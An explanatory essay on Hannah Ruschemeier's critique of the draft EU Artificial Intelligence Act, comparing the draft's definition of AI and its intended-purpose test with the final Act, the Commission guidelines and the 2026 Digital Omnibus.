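# Hannah Ruschemeier on the scope of the draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act

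## What was the draft law, and what did Ruschemeier ask about it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the governments of the member states sit, adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The draft and final versions differ in much of their wording and often in their article numbers. While the draft was still before Parliament, the German public lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier (2023) asked in *AI as a challenge for legal regulation* what the law would apply to, and whether lawmakers can use the term "artificial intelligence" to define that scope.

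An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive, the other main form of EU legislation, requires each state to pass its own law, and those national laws tend to differ. The European Commission explained in its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft that it chose a regulation so that the definition of AI, the bans and the list of risky systems would be the same everywhere. Some governments were already considering national rules, and the Commission feared that these would vary from state to state.

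The Commission based the draft mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. The Commission wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but because it used a power over trade in goods and services, it wrote a law that is largely about products. Ruschemeier and four other members of the Robotics and AI Law Society doubted that Article 114 could justify everything in the text. In *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Ebers, Hoch and colleagues, 2021), they asked how forbidding a public authority to use a system removes a barrier to trade.

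### How the draft Act worked

The Commission considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system, and chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for most others. The draft defined an AI system as software built with any technique listed in Annex I and able to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Ruschemeier read this as covering almost every computer program. But meeting the definition brought few duties by itself, because duties depended on the system's risk category. The memorandum has three categories (unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk), while the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), a web page announcing the draft, has four because it lists "limited risk" separately, though the law is the same either way.

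Article 5 of the draft banned a handful of practices outright:

- manipulating people through subliminal techniques in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or people with disabilities, with the same likely result;
- social scoring by public authorities, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages;
- "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, by law enforcement in publicly accessible places.

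The last ban had wide exceptions. Police could use such systems to search for victims of crime, to prevent a threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Police normally needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU law already required an outside safety assessment, such as certain machines, lifts and medical devices. Or it could have a use listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice. Within each area, only the particular uses the Commission listed were high-risk. In education,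 for example, these included marking exams but not planning the school timetable.

Software for ranking job applications, for example, would have been high-risk because recruitment is on the list. The company selling it would have been its provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. Before the first sale, the company would have had to do the following.

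1. Set up a risk management process covering the system's whole life, including misuse that it could reasonably foresee.
2. Train and test the system on data that were relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete".
3. Write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and supply clear instructions.
4. Design the system so that people could oversee it and override its output, and so that it was suitably accurate and secure.
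5. Check its own quality management and documentation against these requirements, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark familiar from toys and electrical goods, and enter the system in an EU database.

After the sale, the company had to keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents, and a substantial modification required a new assessment. The employer who bought the software was the "user" ("deployer" in the final Act) and also had duties, though the provider had most of them. None of these requirements would have applied if the company had sold similar software for ranking warehouse stock, because they depended on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider gave in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Ruschemeier's best-known objection to this test is that it fails to cover general-purpose systems.

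The draft took much the same approach that the EU has long used for machinery and toys. Under that approach, the law sets essential requirements, technical standards fill in the detail, manufacturers show that their products conform before selling them, and public authorities inspect the market afterwards. For AI inside a product such as a medical device, the draft added its own requirements to the assessment the product already needed. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, providers could do the check themselves. Only biometric identification could require an independent body, and not if the provider followed the official standards.

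Ebers and colleagues thought this left providers too much discretion, and wanted independent control before sale for at least some high-risk systems. As a warning, they pointed to 400,000 defective breast implants that had passed under the CE system. The example is odd because an outside inspection company, TÜV Rheinland, had certified those implants, so the case is evidence against lax outside certification at least as much as against self-assessment. Ruschemeier also calls conformity assessment a doubtful instrument, but she sees a larger problem in the product model. She thinks the draft looks like a liability regime, when it should have been a law protecting the people affected by AI. Product safety is a closer comparison than liability, because the draft had no rules on compensation, as she and her co-authors had pointed out in 2021. Her main complaint still holds, because the draft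 set rules for how providers make a system but gave a rejected job applicant, for example, no right to complain about it.

Outside the high-risk category, the duties were light. Providers had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. Users of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation had to inform the people exposed to it, and anyone publishing a deepfake had to disclose that it was one, subject to some exceptions. Only the voluntary codes covered everything else. The maximum fine was €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for a banned practice or for breaking the data requirements, and €20 million or 4% for most other breaches.

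### The article and its question

Ruschemeier became a junior professor of public law at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a distance-learning university, in May 2022, focusing on data protection and digitalisation. Her CV at Die Junge Akademie (2025), a German academy for younger scholars, lists a chair at Osnabrück since August 2025. She came to the subject from work on fundamental rights. Her doctoral thesis dealt with how separate state interferences with those rights add up, according to the FernUniversität's profile, *Junior-Prof. Dr. Hannah Ruschemeier*. In her article, published in *ERA Forum*, the journal of the Academy of European Law in Trier, she likewise judges the draft by what it would do for the people affected by a system.

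Ruschemeier asks how law can define a technology that changes fast. Legal rules are general and have to last and fit many cases, and democratic lawmaking is slow because it consists of debate and compromise. The Commission tried to solve this problem by writing broadly and making the annexes easy to change. Under Article 4, it could amend the list of techniques through a delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission adopts by itself under powers given to it in a law. Article 7 gave it a similar power to add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. Ruschemeier uses the scope of the draft to test whether this approach can work.

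Ruschemeier begins with the definition of AI. The disciplines that study AI do not agree on one, and she concludes that only definitions tied to a context of use can meet the demands of the rule of law. The main part of the article covers the material scope, meaning the things a law applies to. She argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does almost nothing to narrow this scope, that the risk categories determine it instead, and that these depend largely on intended purpose. The same part discusses whom the law covers. A short discussion of territorial scope follows, and is the most approving passage in the article.

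She then asks who, under the separation of powers, should give a broadly worded law its content. Some scholars hold that courts regulate risky technologies best, because lawsuits are the cheapest way of getting information to lawmakers. Ruschemeier questions whether cost is the right measure, and argues that courts need a coherent framework from the legislature before they can make anything more concrete. She expects the draft's broad definitions to shift power from the legislature to the executive. She does not explain how, but Article 4 is the obvious route, and Hoffmeister (2023), in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, likewise found that it gave the Commission very wide discretion over what AI means. But new techniques had to resemble those already listed, and either Parliament or the Council could stop a delegated act within three months. The Commission had no such discretion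 over the banned practices.

The last part discusses the consequences of a narrow or a wide scope, covering the risk categories, military AI and research. The article ends with the danger that the law would burden open-source software. It has no conclusion, so readers have to work out the overall verdict themselves, and Ruschemeier's statements are hard to reconcile. She calls the breadth of the definition "problematic" early on and "not a disadvantage per se" in the middle. At the end, she considers it justified for the banned practices but too wide for high-risk systems. This last view is the most precise of the three and probably the best one to treat as her position.

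This argument is also the oldest. The paper by Ebers and colleagues, which appeared on 8 October 2021, when Ruschemeier was at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Bochum, makes it in nearly the same words. Her later passages on the components of AI systems, academic research and open-source software also closely match that paper, so agreement between the two texts is not independent support for either. She added the legal theory, which covers what a legal definition has to achieve and why the word "AI" matters so little in the draft. The earlier paper was a wider and more practical survey, with proposals on enforcement, technical standards and data quality, and it welcomed the risk-based approach.

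### The article in the legislative timetable

The European Commission published its first thoughts on regulating AI in April 2018 and a white paper in February 2020. It reported that most respondents to the consultation on the white paper wanted a narrow, clear and precise definition of AI. The draft of April 2021 defined AI broadly instead, and the definition became one of its most disputed parts. The political groups in Parliament had tabled 3,312 amendments by the deadline of 1 June 2022. Ruschemeier counts 226 to Article 3, which contains the definition of an AI system. That article also contained more than forty other definitions, so the figure does not show how many members objected to this one, but some of the amendments would have deleted the list of techniques.

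*ERA Forum* accepted her article on 15 December 2022 and published it online on 9 January 2023. She takes account of changes proposed in November 2021, probably those in the compromise text that the Council's presidency circulated on the 29th of that month (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late for her to consider, so her remarks on general-purpose systems were not a response to the excitement over chatbots. The Council's negotiating position, settled that December, also came too late. According to Hoffmeister, the Council narrowed the definition, dropped statistical methods from the techniques it covered, and removed the Commission's power to add new ones. By the time the article appeared, one of the two lawmaking bodies had therefore moved towards her view on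 the definition and opposed the power that best supported her worry about the executive.

Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023, and negotiations between the institutions followed. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is dated 13 June 2024. Its high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, but the technical standards that providers needed would not be ready by then. Parliament and the Council therefore amended the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI. They adopted it in June 2026 for entry into force in July, as the law firm Freshfields explained in *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, no provider has had to comply with these requirements, which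 were central to the draft the Commission proposed more than five years earlier.

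## Was the draft's definition of AI too broad?

Ruschemeier starts from the rule-of-law principle that people must be able to work out what the law requires of them and rely on the answer. From this she derives five tests for a legal definition, which apply in varying degrees: inclusiveness, precision, comprehensiveness, practicability and permanence. On inclusiveness, a definition is too broad if it covers cases irrelevant to the law's purpose, and too narrow if it leaves out cases the law needs to cover. Permanence means that a rule must be general enough to fit many future cases. By "comprehensiveness" she probably means comprehensibility, since when she applies the tests she asks whether definitions of AI are understandable rather than complete.

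She draws here on the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose list closely matches hers. His *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2021) sets out six requirements, gives the origin of each, and grades existing definitions of AI against them.

| Schuett's requirement | Its origin | Ruschemeier's nearest test | Do existing definitions meet it, in Schuett's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Proportionality | Inclusiveness | No |
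| Not under-inclusive | Effectiveness | Inclusiveness | No |
| Precise | Legal certainty | Precision | No |
| Understandable | Legal certainty | Comprehensiveness | Debatable |
| Practicable | Good lawmaking practice | Practicability | Debatable |
| Flexible | Good lawmaking practice | Permanence | Yes |

Schuett points out that many definitions cover any system that can achieve goals. This includes game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate, but leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal. Other definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which experts cannot agree how to define. Ruschemeier's overall verdict repeats Schuett's almost word for word, so it is not an independent assessment. She adds that "autonomy", the word lawyers often use instead of "intelligence", is just as hard to define. She wants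 definitions tied to a context of use, because an autonomous weapon and a spam filter may both be AI systems but hardly raise the same problems.

One objection is that laws are full of vague words and courts cope with them. Schuett replies that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that leaving it to the courts only changes who has to solve the problem. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that a broad definition makes a law over-inclusive, because that depends on what else the law requires before it imposes a duty.

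Schuett proposes dropping the term AI and defining a law's scope by the risks it should reduce. Lawmakers would name a technique, a use or a capability, and preferably combine them. A rule might cover facial recognition systems used by the police and built with supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. No single element is enough, because supervised learning is often harmless, and a rule for machines that can move physical objects would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. Even a combination can leave gaps, since a rule limited to supervised learning would not cover a program that did the same harm with another technique.

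### A "Software Act"

Article 3(1) of the draft Act had two parts. An AI system was software that could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, for objectives set by people, and that influenced its surroundings by doing so. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from Annex I:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that specialists have written down;
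- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

Ruschemeier observes that the only thing these techniques have in common is that they process data. She therefore calls the draft a "Software Act". That is a slight exaggeration. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) put it more carefully in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, writing that the definition might not cover all software but covered some features of most software.

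She also calls the term AI an "empty shell", which the Commission presumably used for communications purposes. Both the phrase and the explanation come from Schuett's paper, where they come close to praise, because Schuett thought the draft already did roughly what the paper recommended. Its substance lay in a list of techniques combined with a list of uses. Schuett wanted the Commission to say so openly, distinguish between techniques, and add capabilities. For instance, the draft treated a recruitment program that uses simple statistics the same as one that uses supervised learning, although they pose different risks.

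On this last point, Ruschemeier's best argument is that how wide the definition should be depends on the part of the law. She thinks a wide definition is right for the banned practices, because a person whom the authorities score unfairly, or whom a program manipulates, suffers the same harm whether the program learned from data or followed written rules. But the Commission designed the high-risk requirements for problems typical of machine learning: opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour. A simple rule-based program has few or none of these features, so applying all the requirements to it would be overregulation.

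This is convincing about the reasons for the requirements, though the practical burden would have varied. Rules on training data would hardly have affected a program that has none, whereas those on documentation, logging and human oversight would have applied in full. A simple program can also do serious damage in a sensitive area. Whether the draft regulated such programs too heavily therefore depends on whether the high-risk rules are meant to deal with machine learning or to protect people in those areas. Ruschemeier insists elsewhere that only the effect on protected legal interests matters, not the technique. On that view, the case for exempting simple programs is weaker than she suggests.

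### Did the definition filter anything?

Ruschemeier even says that the definition had no filtering function. It did exclude very little, but every duty in the draft, including the bans and the transparency duties, applied only to AI systems. A chatbot that met the definition had to disclose that it was a chatbot, whatever its risk category. A narrower definition would have exempted some programs from these rules too.

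The definition also affected software on which the draft imposed no duties. Many EU laws under Article 114 fully harmonise a field, so member states may not add stricter rules of their own. A broader field therefore displaces more national law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the draft's field covered all AI systems, although nearly all its duties concerned a small part of them. A state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market, for example, would have had to rely on narrow exceptions and ask the Commission for approval.

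Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found the position less clear for rules on the *use* of AI. In a case brought by the tobacco company Philip Morris, the Court of Justice had left states room for rules of their own, but the directive in that case was worded to harmonise only "certain aspects" of packaging. The draft Act had no such wording for its scope as a whole. They therefore thought that France might have to stop applying its rules on the transparency of algorithms in the public sector, and concluded that the draft might deregulate more than it regulated.

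They were describing a risk, since only the Court could have settled the point, but it is the strongest reason to doubt that the broad definition was harmless. Ruschemeier mentions that states would have to set aside conflicting national rules, but she does so under territorial scope and doesn't connect it with the definition. The issue remains in the final Act, whose first recital (part of its explanatory preamble) aims to stop member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act allows it. The Act's duties therefore don't apply to programs outside the definition, but member states can regulate them.

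Supporters of a wide definition mostly worry about loopholes. The law firm CMS makes this case in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, which also defends the breadth of the final definition. CMS argues that researchers keep inventing new kinds of AI, so any narrow wording would soon have gaps, and that the risk categories spare harmless systems anyway. Supporters of a narrow definition want companies to know whether the law applies to them. Hoffmeister adds that a wide definition could burden many firms and discourage investment, but considers the choice ultimately political. The CMS argument works for the duties the Act imposes, but it does not cover the Act's displacement of national law, which does not depend on a system's risk category.

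### The final definition and three programs

Parliament and the Council dropped the technique list and adopted a definition close to the OECD's. Under Article 3(1) of the final Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that can operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

The autonomy requirement excludes very little software. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that a program is autonomous enough if it produces the output by itself, even when a person enters the data by hand. The definition therefore has to rely on inference to separate AI from other software. Recital 12 uses "inference" to mean either obtaining outputs from inputs or deriving models or algorithms from data. It excludes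 programs that merely execute "rules defined solely by natural persons". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) accordingly sorts its examples by whether a system infers *how* to decide its outputs.

Three programs illustrate what changed: a benefits calculator that applies rules written by officials, a CV screener that learned from past hiring decisions, and a spam filter that learned from labelled emails.

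| Program | Under the draft Act | Under the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits calculator | AI system, on Ruschemeier's reading; high-risk if an authority uses it to decide who is eligible | Probably not an AI system |
| CV screener | AI system; high-risk | AI system; high-risk |
| Spam filter | AI system; no high-risk requirements | AI system; no high-risk requirements |

The Commission uses a spam filter as an example of an AI system, but the calculator is harder to classify. Recital 12 also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, and the guidelines include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, whose knowledge came from doctors. People wrote the rules for both the expert systems and the calculator. An expert system seems to differ because it combines its rules to reach a conclusion, while a calculator just carries them out. The distinction is subtle, and *What's Really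 Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the safety of automated driving, objects that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could count as inferring.

So the final Act largely gives Ruschemeier the exemption for simple programs that she wanted. But simple programs can also do harm. As Ruschemeier and Bareis recount in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple algorithm to compare welfare payments with annual tax data, and wrongly treated recipients as potential cheats because it relied on averages of their income. Australia scrapped the unlawful scheme in 2020. A similar program in the EU would have been a high-risk system under the draft, but could well fall outside the final Act.

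Ruschemeier and Bareis still find the definition "rather broad" and think it includes simple decision-making systems as well as machine learning. This lets the law reach many kinds of algorithms, but the unclear wording leaves room for loopholes. As in Ruschemeier's earlier article, the definition that matters most is that of the high-risk category. But their main complaint is that the text treats AI as a purely technical object and ignores the social relations in which people use it. Besides Robodebt, they cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud after an algorithm had flagged them.

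Both cases support the view that context matters more than technique. But they are hard to reconcile with Ruschemeier's earlier claim that covering simple programs would be overregulation. They also show a more immediate problem than the missing social dimension. If recital 12 excludes a program like Robodebt, the high-risk list won't apply to it, however well the list describes the setting.

### Who decides what counts as AI?

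Ruschemeier expected a shift towards the executive, and the clearest route for it was the Commission's power to amend the list of techniques. The Commission lost that power, but Article 96 of the final Act requires it to issue guidelines on applying the definition. It published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

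The guidelines exclude four groups of programs from the definition. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) summarises them with the Commission's examples: programs that improve mathematical optimisation, basic data processing such as filtering a database, classical heuristics such as those in a chess program, and simple predictions such as a forecast based on an average. The problem is the optimisation group, where the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression.

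Logistic regression estimates the probability of an event, such as a borrower's failure to repay. With facts x₁ to xₙ about the borrower, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)).

In logistic regression, a person chooses the formula, and the computer finds the weights that best fit past cases. Lenders often turn the result into a scorecard. In one example from *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026), an applicant gets 8 points for never having been 30 to 59 days late with a payment, loses 13 for one such delay, and loses 29 for two or more. Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but if logistic regression is not AI, many of the systems lenders use are not covered. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) noted that the exclusion could also exempt many insurance systems from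 the high-risk duties.

It is unclear whether the Commission meant this. It says these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", although under recital 12 the capacity to infer does go beyond it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, pointed out this contradiction in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It also argued that the exclusion covers regression only when used to optimise other systems, so the law still covers regression models that an authority or a company uses to make decisions about people.

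Poretschkin and Naeven tried to make the question more precise by grading how far data shape a system:

- **Level 0:** people fix every rule in advance.
- **Level 1:** people fix the formula and data set the numbers in it, as in logistic regression.
- **Level 2:** data select among structures that people have defined, for instance by choosing which facts to include.
- **Level 3:** data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
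- **Level 4:** data also determine how the system represents its inputs, as in large language models.

Level 0 is outside the definition, and Levels 3 and 4 are inside it. Level 1 could be either. If the guidelines exclude regression, fitting the numbers is not enough to bring a model inside the definition, but one could equally say that a model fitted to data is "derived" from data. Poretschkin and Naeven also found that the whole process of building a scorecard counts, including how much experts decided by hand. Two lenders could therefore have similar scorecards but different legal duties, depending on whether a person or a program chose the income bands.

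The episode partly confirms Ruschemeier's prediction. An earlier compromise draft in the Council had named logistic regression as a machine learning technique. The legislature then chose more abstract wording, and the Commission issued guidelines that seem to exclude logistic regression. The Commission's power here is weaker than the one in the draft, because a court or a national authority can disregard the guidelines. But companies must decide now whether to prepare for the high-risk rules, and the Commission's reading is the obvious one to follow until the Court settles the question. The Commission gained this influence more from the definition's vagueness than from its breadth, and used it to narrow the law.

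Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, think the problem lies in the word "infer". They use COMPAS, an American tool that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime, to show that fairly simple software can produce high-risk outcomes. They also warn of regulatory arbitrage, where companies design their systems to avoid the law. For example, a developer can use machine learning to set the points in a scorecard, then sell the finished table as a set of fixed rules.

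They propose to look at "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity. This would better fit the reasons behind the high-risk requirements, since opacity and autonomous behaviour matter largely because they make a system hard to control. But "limited" is a matter of degree, so the proposal may do no better on Schuett's test of precision. It might not cover Robodebt either, because officials could have changed the faulty rule at any time.

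## Did sorting by intended purpose leave out general-purpose AI?

Nearly any program could count as AI under the draft, so the high-risk rules determined which programs carried serious duties. Software outside regulated products was high-risk only if its intended purpose matched a use in Annex III. At this stage, it didn't matter what else the software could do, how customers actually used it or what misuse the provider could foresee.

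Ruschemeier objects that intended purpose is a subjective category, which makes the law uncertain and gives providers a disproportionate role in applying it. The charge of subjectivity is overstated, because Article 3(12) of the draft tied the purpose to the provider's written materials, which an inspector could read instead of guessing what the provider had in mind. But the provider writes those materials, so two firms could sell the same text-sorting program, one for "documents" and the other for "job applications", and only the second would have a high-risk system.

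The final Act also leaves providers to judge whether a system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk class. *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that Article 6(3) exempts such a system if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares the ground for a human assessment. The provider documents its reasons and enters the system in the EU database. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

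Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), for example, a program that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk because it affects who can get the job. This ties classification more closely to a system's effect on people, as Ruschemeier wanted, though the provider is still the first to judge that effect.

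She also objects that Annex III lists settings, such as employment and law enforcement, when it should start from protected legal interests, such as privacy or equal treatment. She accepts the settings as a rough template but thinks they miss much of digital life. Nearly everything on social media, including content moderation and the analysis of users' behaviour, fell outside the draft. This is a good example, but her objection is in some tension with her view that only definitions tied to context can work, because Annex III is a list of contexts.

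A list of interests would also be harder to apply. Almost any program that handles personal data affects privacy, so a company could not tell from that word alone whether its product was high-risk. The draft did use legal interests elsewhere, by requiring the Commission to weigh possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights before adding a use to Annex III. That seems a better place for them, although the Commission still could not have added social media, which lay outside the eight areas where it could add uses.

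### The loophole

In one five-sentence paragraph, Ruschemeier argues that a general-purpose system may match nothing in Annex III, and so escape the high-risk class, because it has no single purpose. Many products can share the same underlying model, called a foundation model in the 2022 debate, and if that model is biased, the bias can reach every sector that uses it. She attributes part of this argument to critics, and her footnote cites a news article in *Science|Business*, which covers research policy.

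Sorting by intended purpose suited older systems better. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain that developers used to need a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task. They mention a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did much worse on similar scans from another. A foundation model can be the base for many different applications.

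Her paragraph combines two problems: how systems are classified, and who in the supply chain can fix a fault. The classification loophole was narrower than it sounds, because only the company that sold the general system would have avoided the duties. A company that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would still have been the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties. Even with its product correctly classified, that company would have had to answer for training data that it had never seen and could not change.

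Ruschemeier adds that amendments proposed in November 2021 named general-purpose systems but would not automatically include them. Her footnote cites Parliament's draft report, but the committees published that in April 2022, so it cannot be the right text. She almost certainly means the compromise text from the Council's Slovenian presidency. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes a recital from it, under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose" and would not in themselves trigger any requirement. The Council of the EU noted in a progress report that the same compromise excluded national security, which Ruschemeier also attributes to "the amendments".

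Her summary is milder than the text, which turned the loophole into an express exemption, and it was also out of date. In May 2022 the French presidency proposed deleting the exemption and applying some of the duties to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). A note from the Council of the EU shows that, in the 2023 negotiations, the Council's text had an article on general-purpose systems and Parliament's had one on foundation models. Gstrein and colleagues count the regulation of general-purpose AI among the most controversial issues, and the negotiators settled it only on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks.

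### Separate rules for models

The final Act separates the model from the system. According to *Recital 97*, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The developer's duties begin when it places the model on the market and continue when the model becomes part of a system, whatever the system's purpose.

Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to most open-source models. The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, which is risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through products built on the models. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report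 serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. For language models of the usual design, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

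This looks like the opposite of what Ruschemeier asked for, since the number reflects how a developer made the model, not how it affects people. According to *AI Act* (2025), an overview by the European Parliament's research service, the law regulates systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities. But a general model has no single context to assess, which is the basis of her loophole argument, so duties at the level of the model require a different test.

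Compute is a practical choice for that test because developers can estimate it before training starts, authorities can check it before anyone uses the model, and it roughly tracks capability. The test also creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the stricter class. A developer can try to rebut it, and the Commission can put a smaller model in that class on other grounds, including its number of business users, which is a better indicator of its effect on society.

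However, as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which again gives power to the executive.

Compute is also a poor indicator of bias, the problem Ruschemeier raised. Developers of models below the threshold mainly have to document them and disclose information about them. For models above it, the code of practice that the Commission recommends for compliance singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, although developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights. The final Act covers the models that the draft left out, but it therefore does rather little about her own example.

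It does more to answer her question about whether each component from a different firm must conform to the law, and who is responsible if one does not. The provider of the finished high-risk system is responsible for the whole, and must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), expressly includes suppliers of AI models in this rule. The Commission's draft guidelines also treat linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so a provider can't avoid the law by dividing a program into harmless-looking parts.

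### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot for office work, and an employer pastes in fifty CVs and asks for the best five.

Under the draft, the chatbot was not high-risk unless its maker presented it as a recruitment tool. The employer's decision to use it for recruitment did not clearly change this. Article 28 treated a user as a provider if the user changed the purpose of a system that was already high-risk, but it had no such rule for other systems. A regulator might have argued that the employer had put a new recruitment system into service for its own use, but the draft left this unclear. Quite possibly, nobody would have had the duties that came with a high-risk system, although the applicants faced much the same danger as they would have from specialised software.

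Article 25 of the final Act closes this gap. An employer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, and this expressly applies to general-purpose systems. The Commission's draft guidelines classify a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it. The chatbot's maker must give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If it has, a small firm could have to assess and document the system without help from the company that built it.

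The draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 move much of this burden back to the maker. If a maker presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples promote them. This reverses the Slovenian proposal of 2021, which imposed no duties on general-purpose systems because it considered them to have no intended purpose.

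DLA Piper reads the guidelines as largely confirming that whoever directs a chatbot to a high-risk use is responsible for compliance, but notes that the new presumption complicates matters for makers. The presumption and the rule on changed purposes cannot both apply to the same chatbot, because the rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the maker has not ruled out recruitment, the chatbot is high-risk from the start, and an employer that uses it for recruitment is an ordinary deployer. If the maker has excluded recruitment throughout its materials, that employer becomes the provider. The result still depends on what the maker writes, as Ruschemeier complained, but the maker can no longer avoid the high-risk rules by staying vague.

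A court might not accept this reading. Article 3(12) refers to the specific context and conditions of use the provider states, and an advertisement for "any task" arguably states none. The guidelines are neither binding nor final. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. It appears not to have done so by early December.

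### Where the 2026 amendments kept the purpose test and where they left it

The Omnibus also changed the other route into the high-risk class, through regulated products. Part of the definition of a "safety component" covers components that fulfil a safety function. A component now does so only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines according to a recital, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software used only for such things as convenience or efficiency does not meet this test. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety also counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. A program that shortens the wait for a lift is therefore outside the category unless a fault in it could injure someone. The new exclusions apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing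 the scope of the safety component*.

In the same law, Parliament and the Council banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban goes well beyond intended purpose. Companies may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards when such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. A test based only on intended purpose would have missed general image generators, whose makers do not advertise this use.

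The ban shows that EU law can regulate a general-purpose system by what it can foreseeably do. That approach would be harder to apply to hiring. A developer can train a system to refuse to produce a certain kind of image, but it is much less clear which rankings of job applicants a chatbot should refuse to produce.

### Purpose limitation for models

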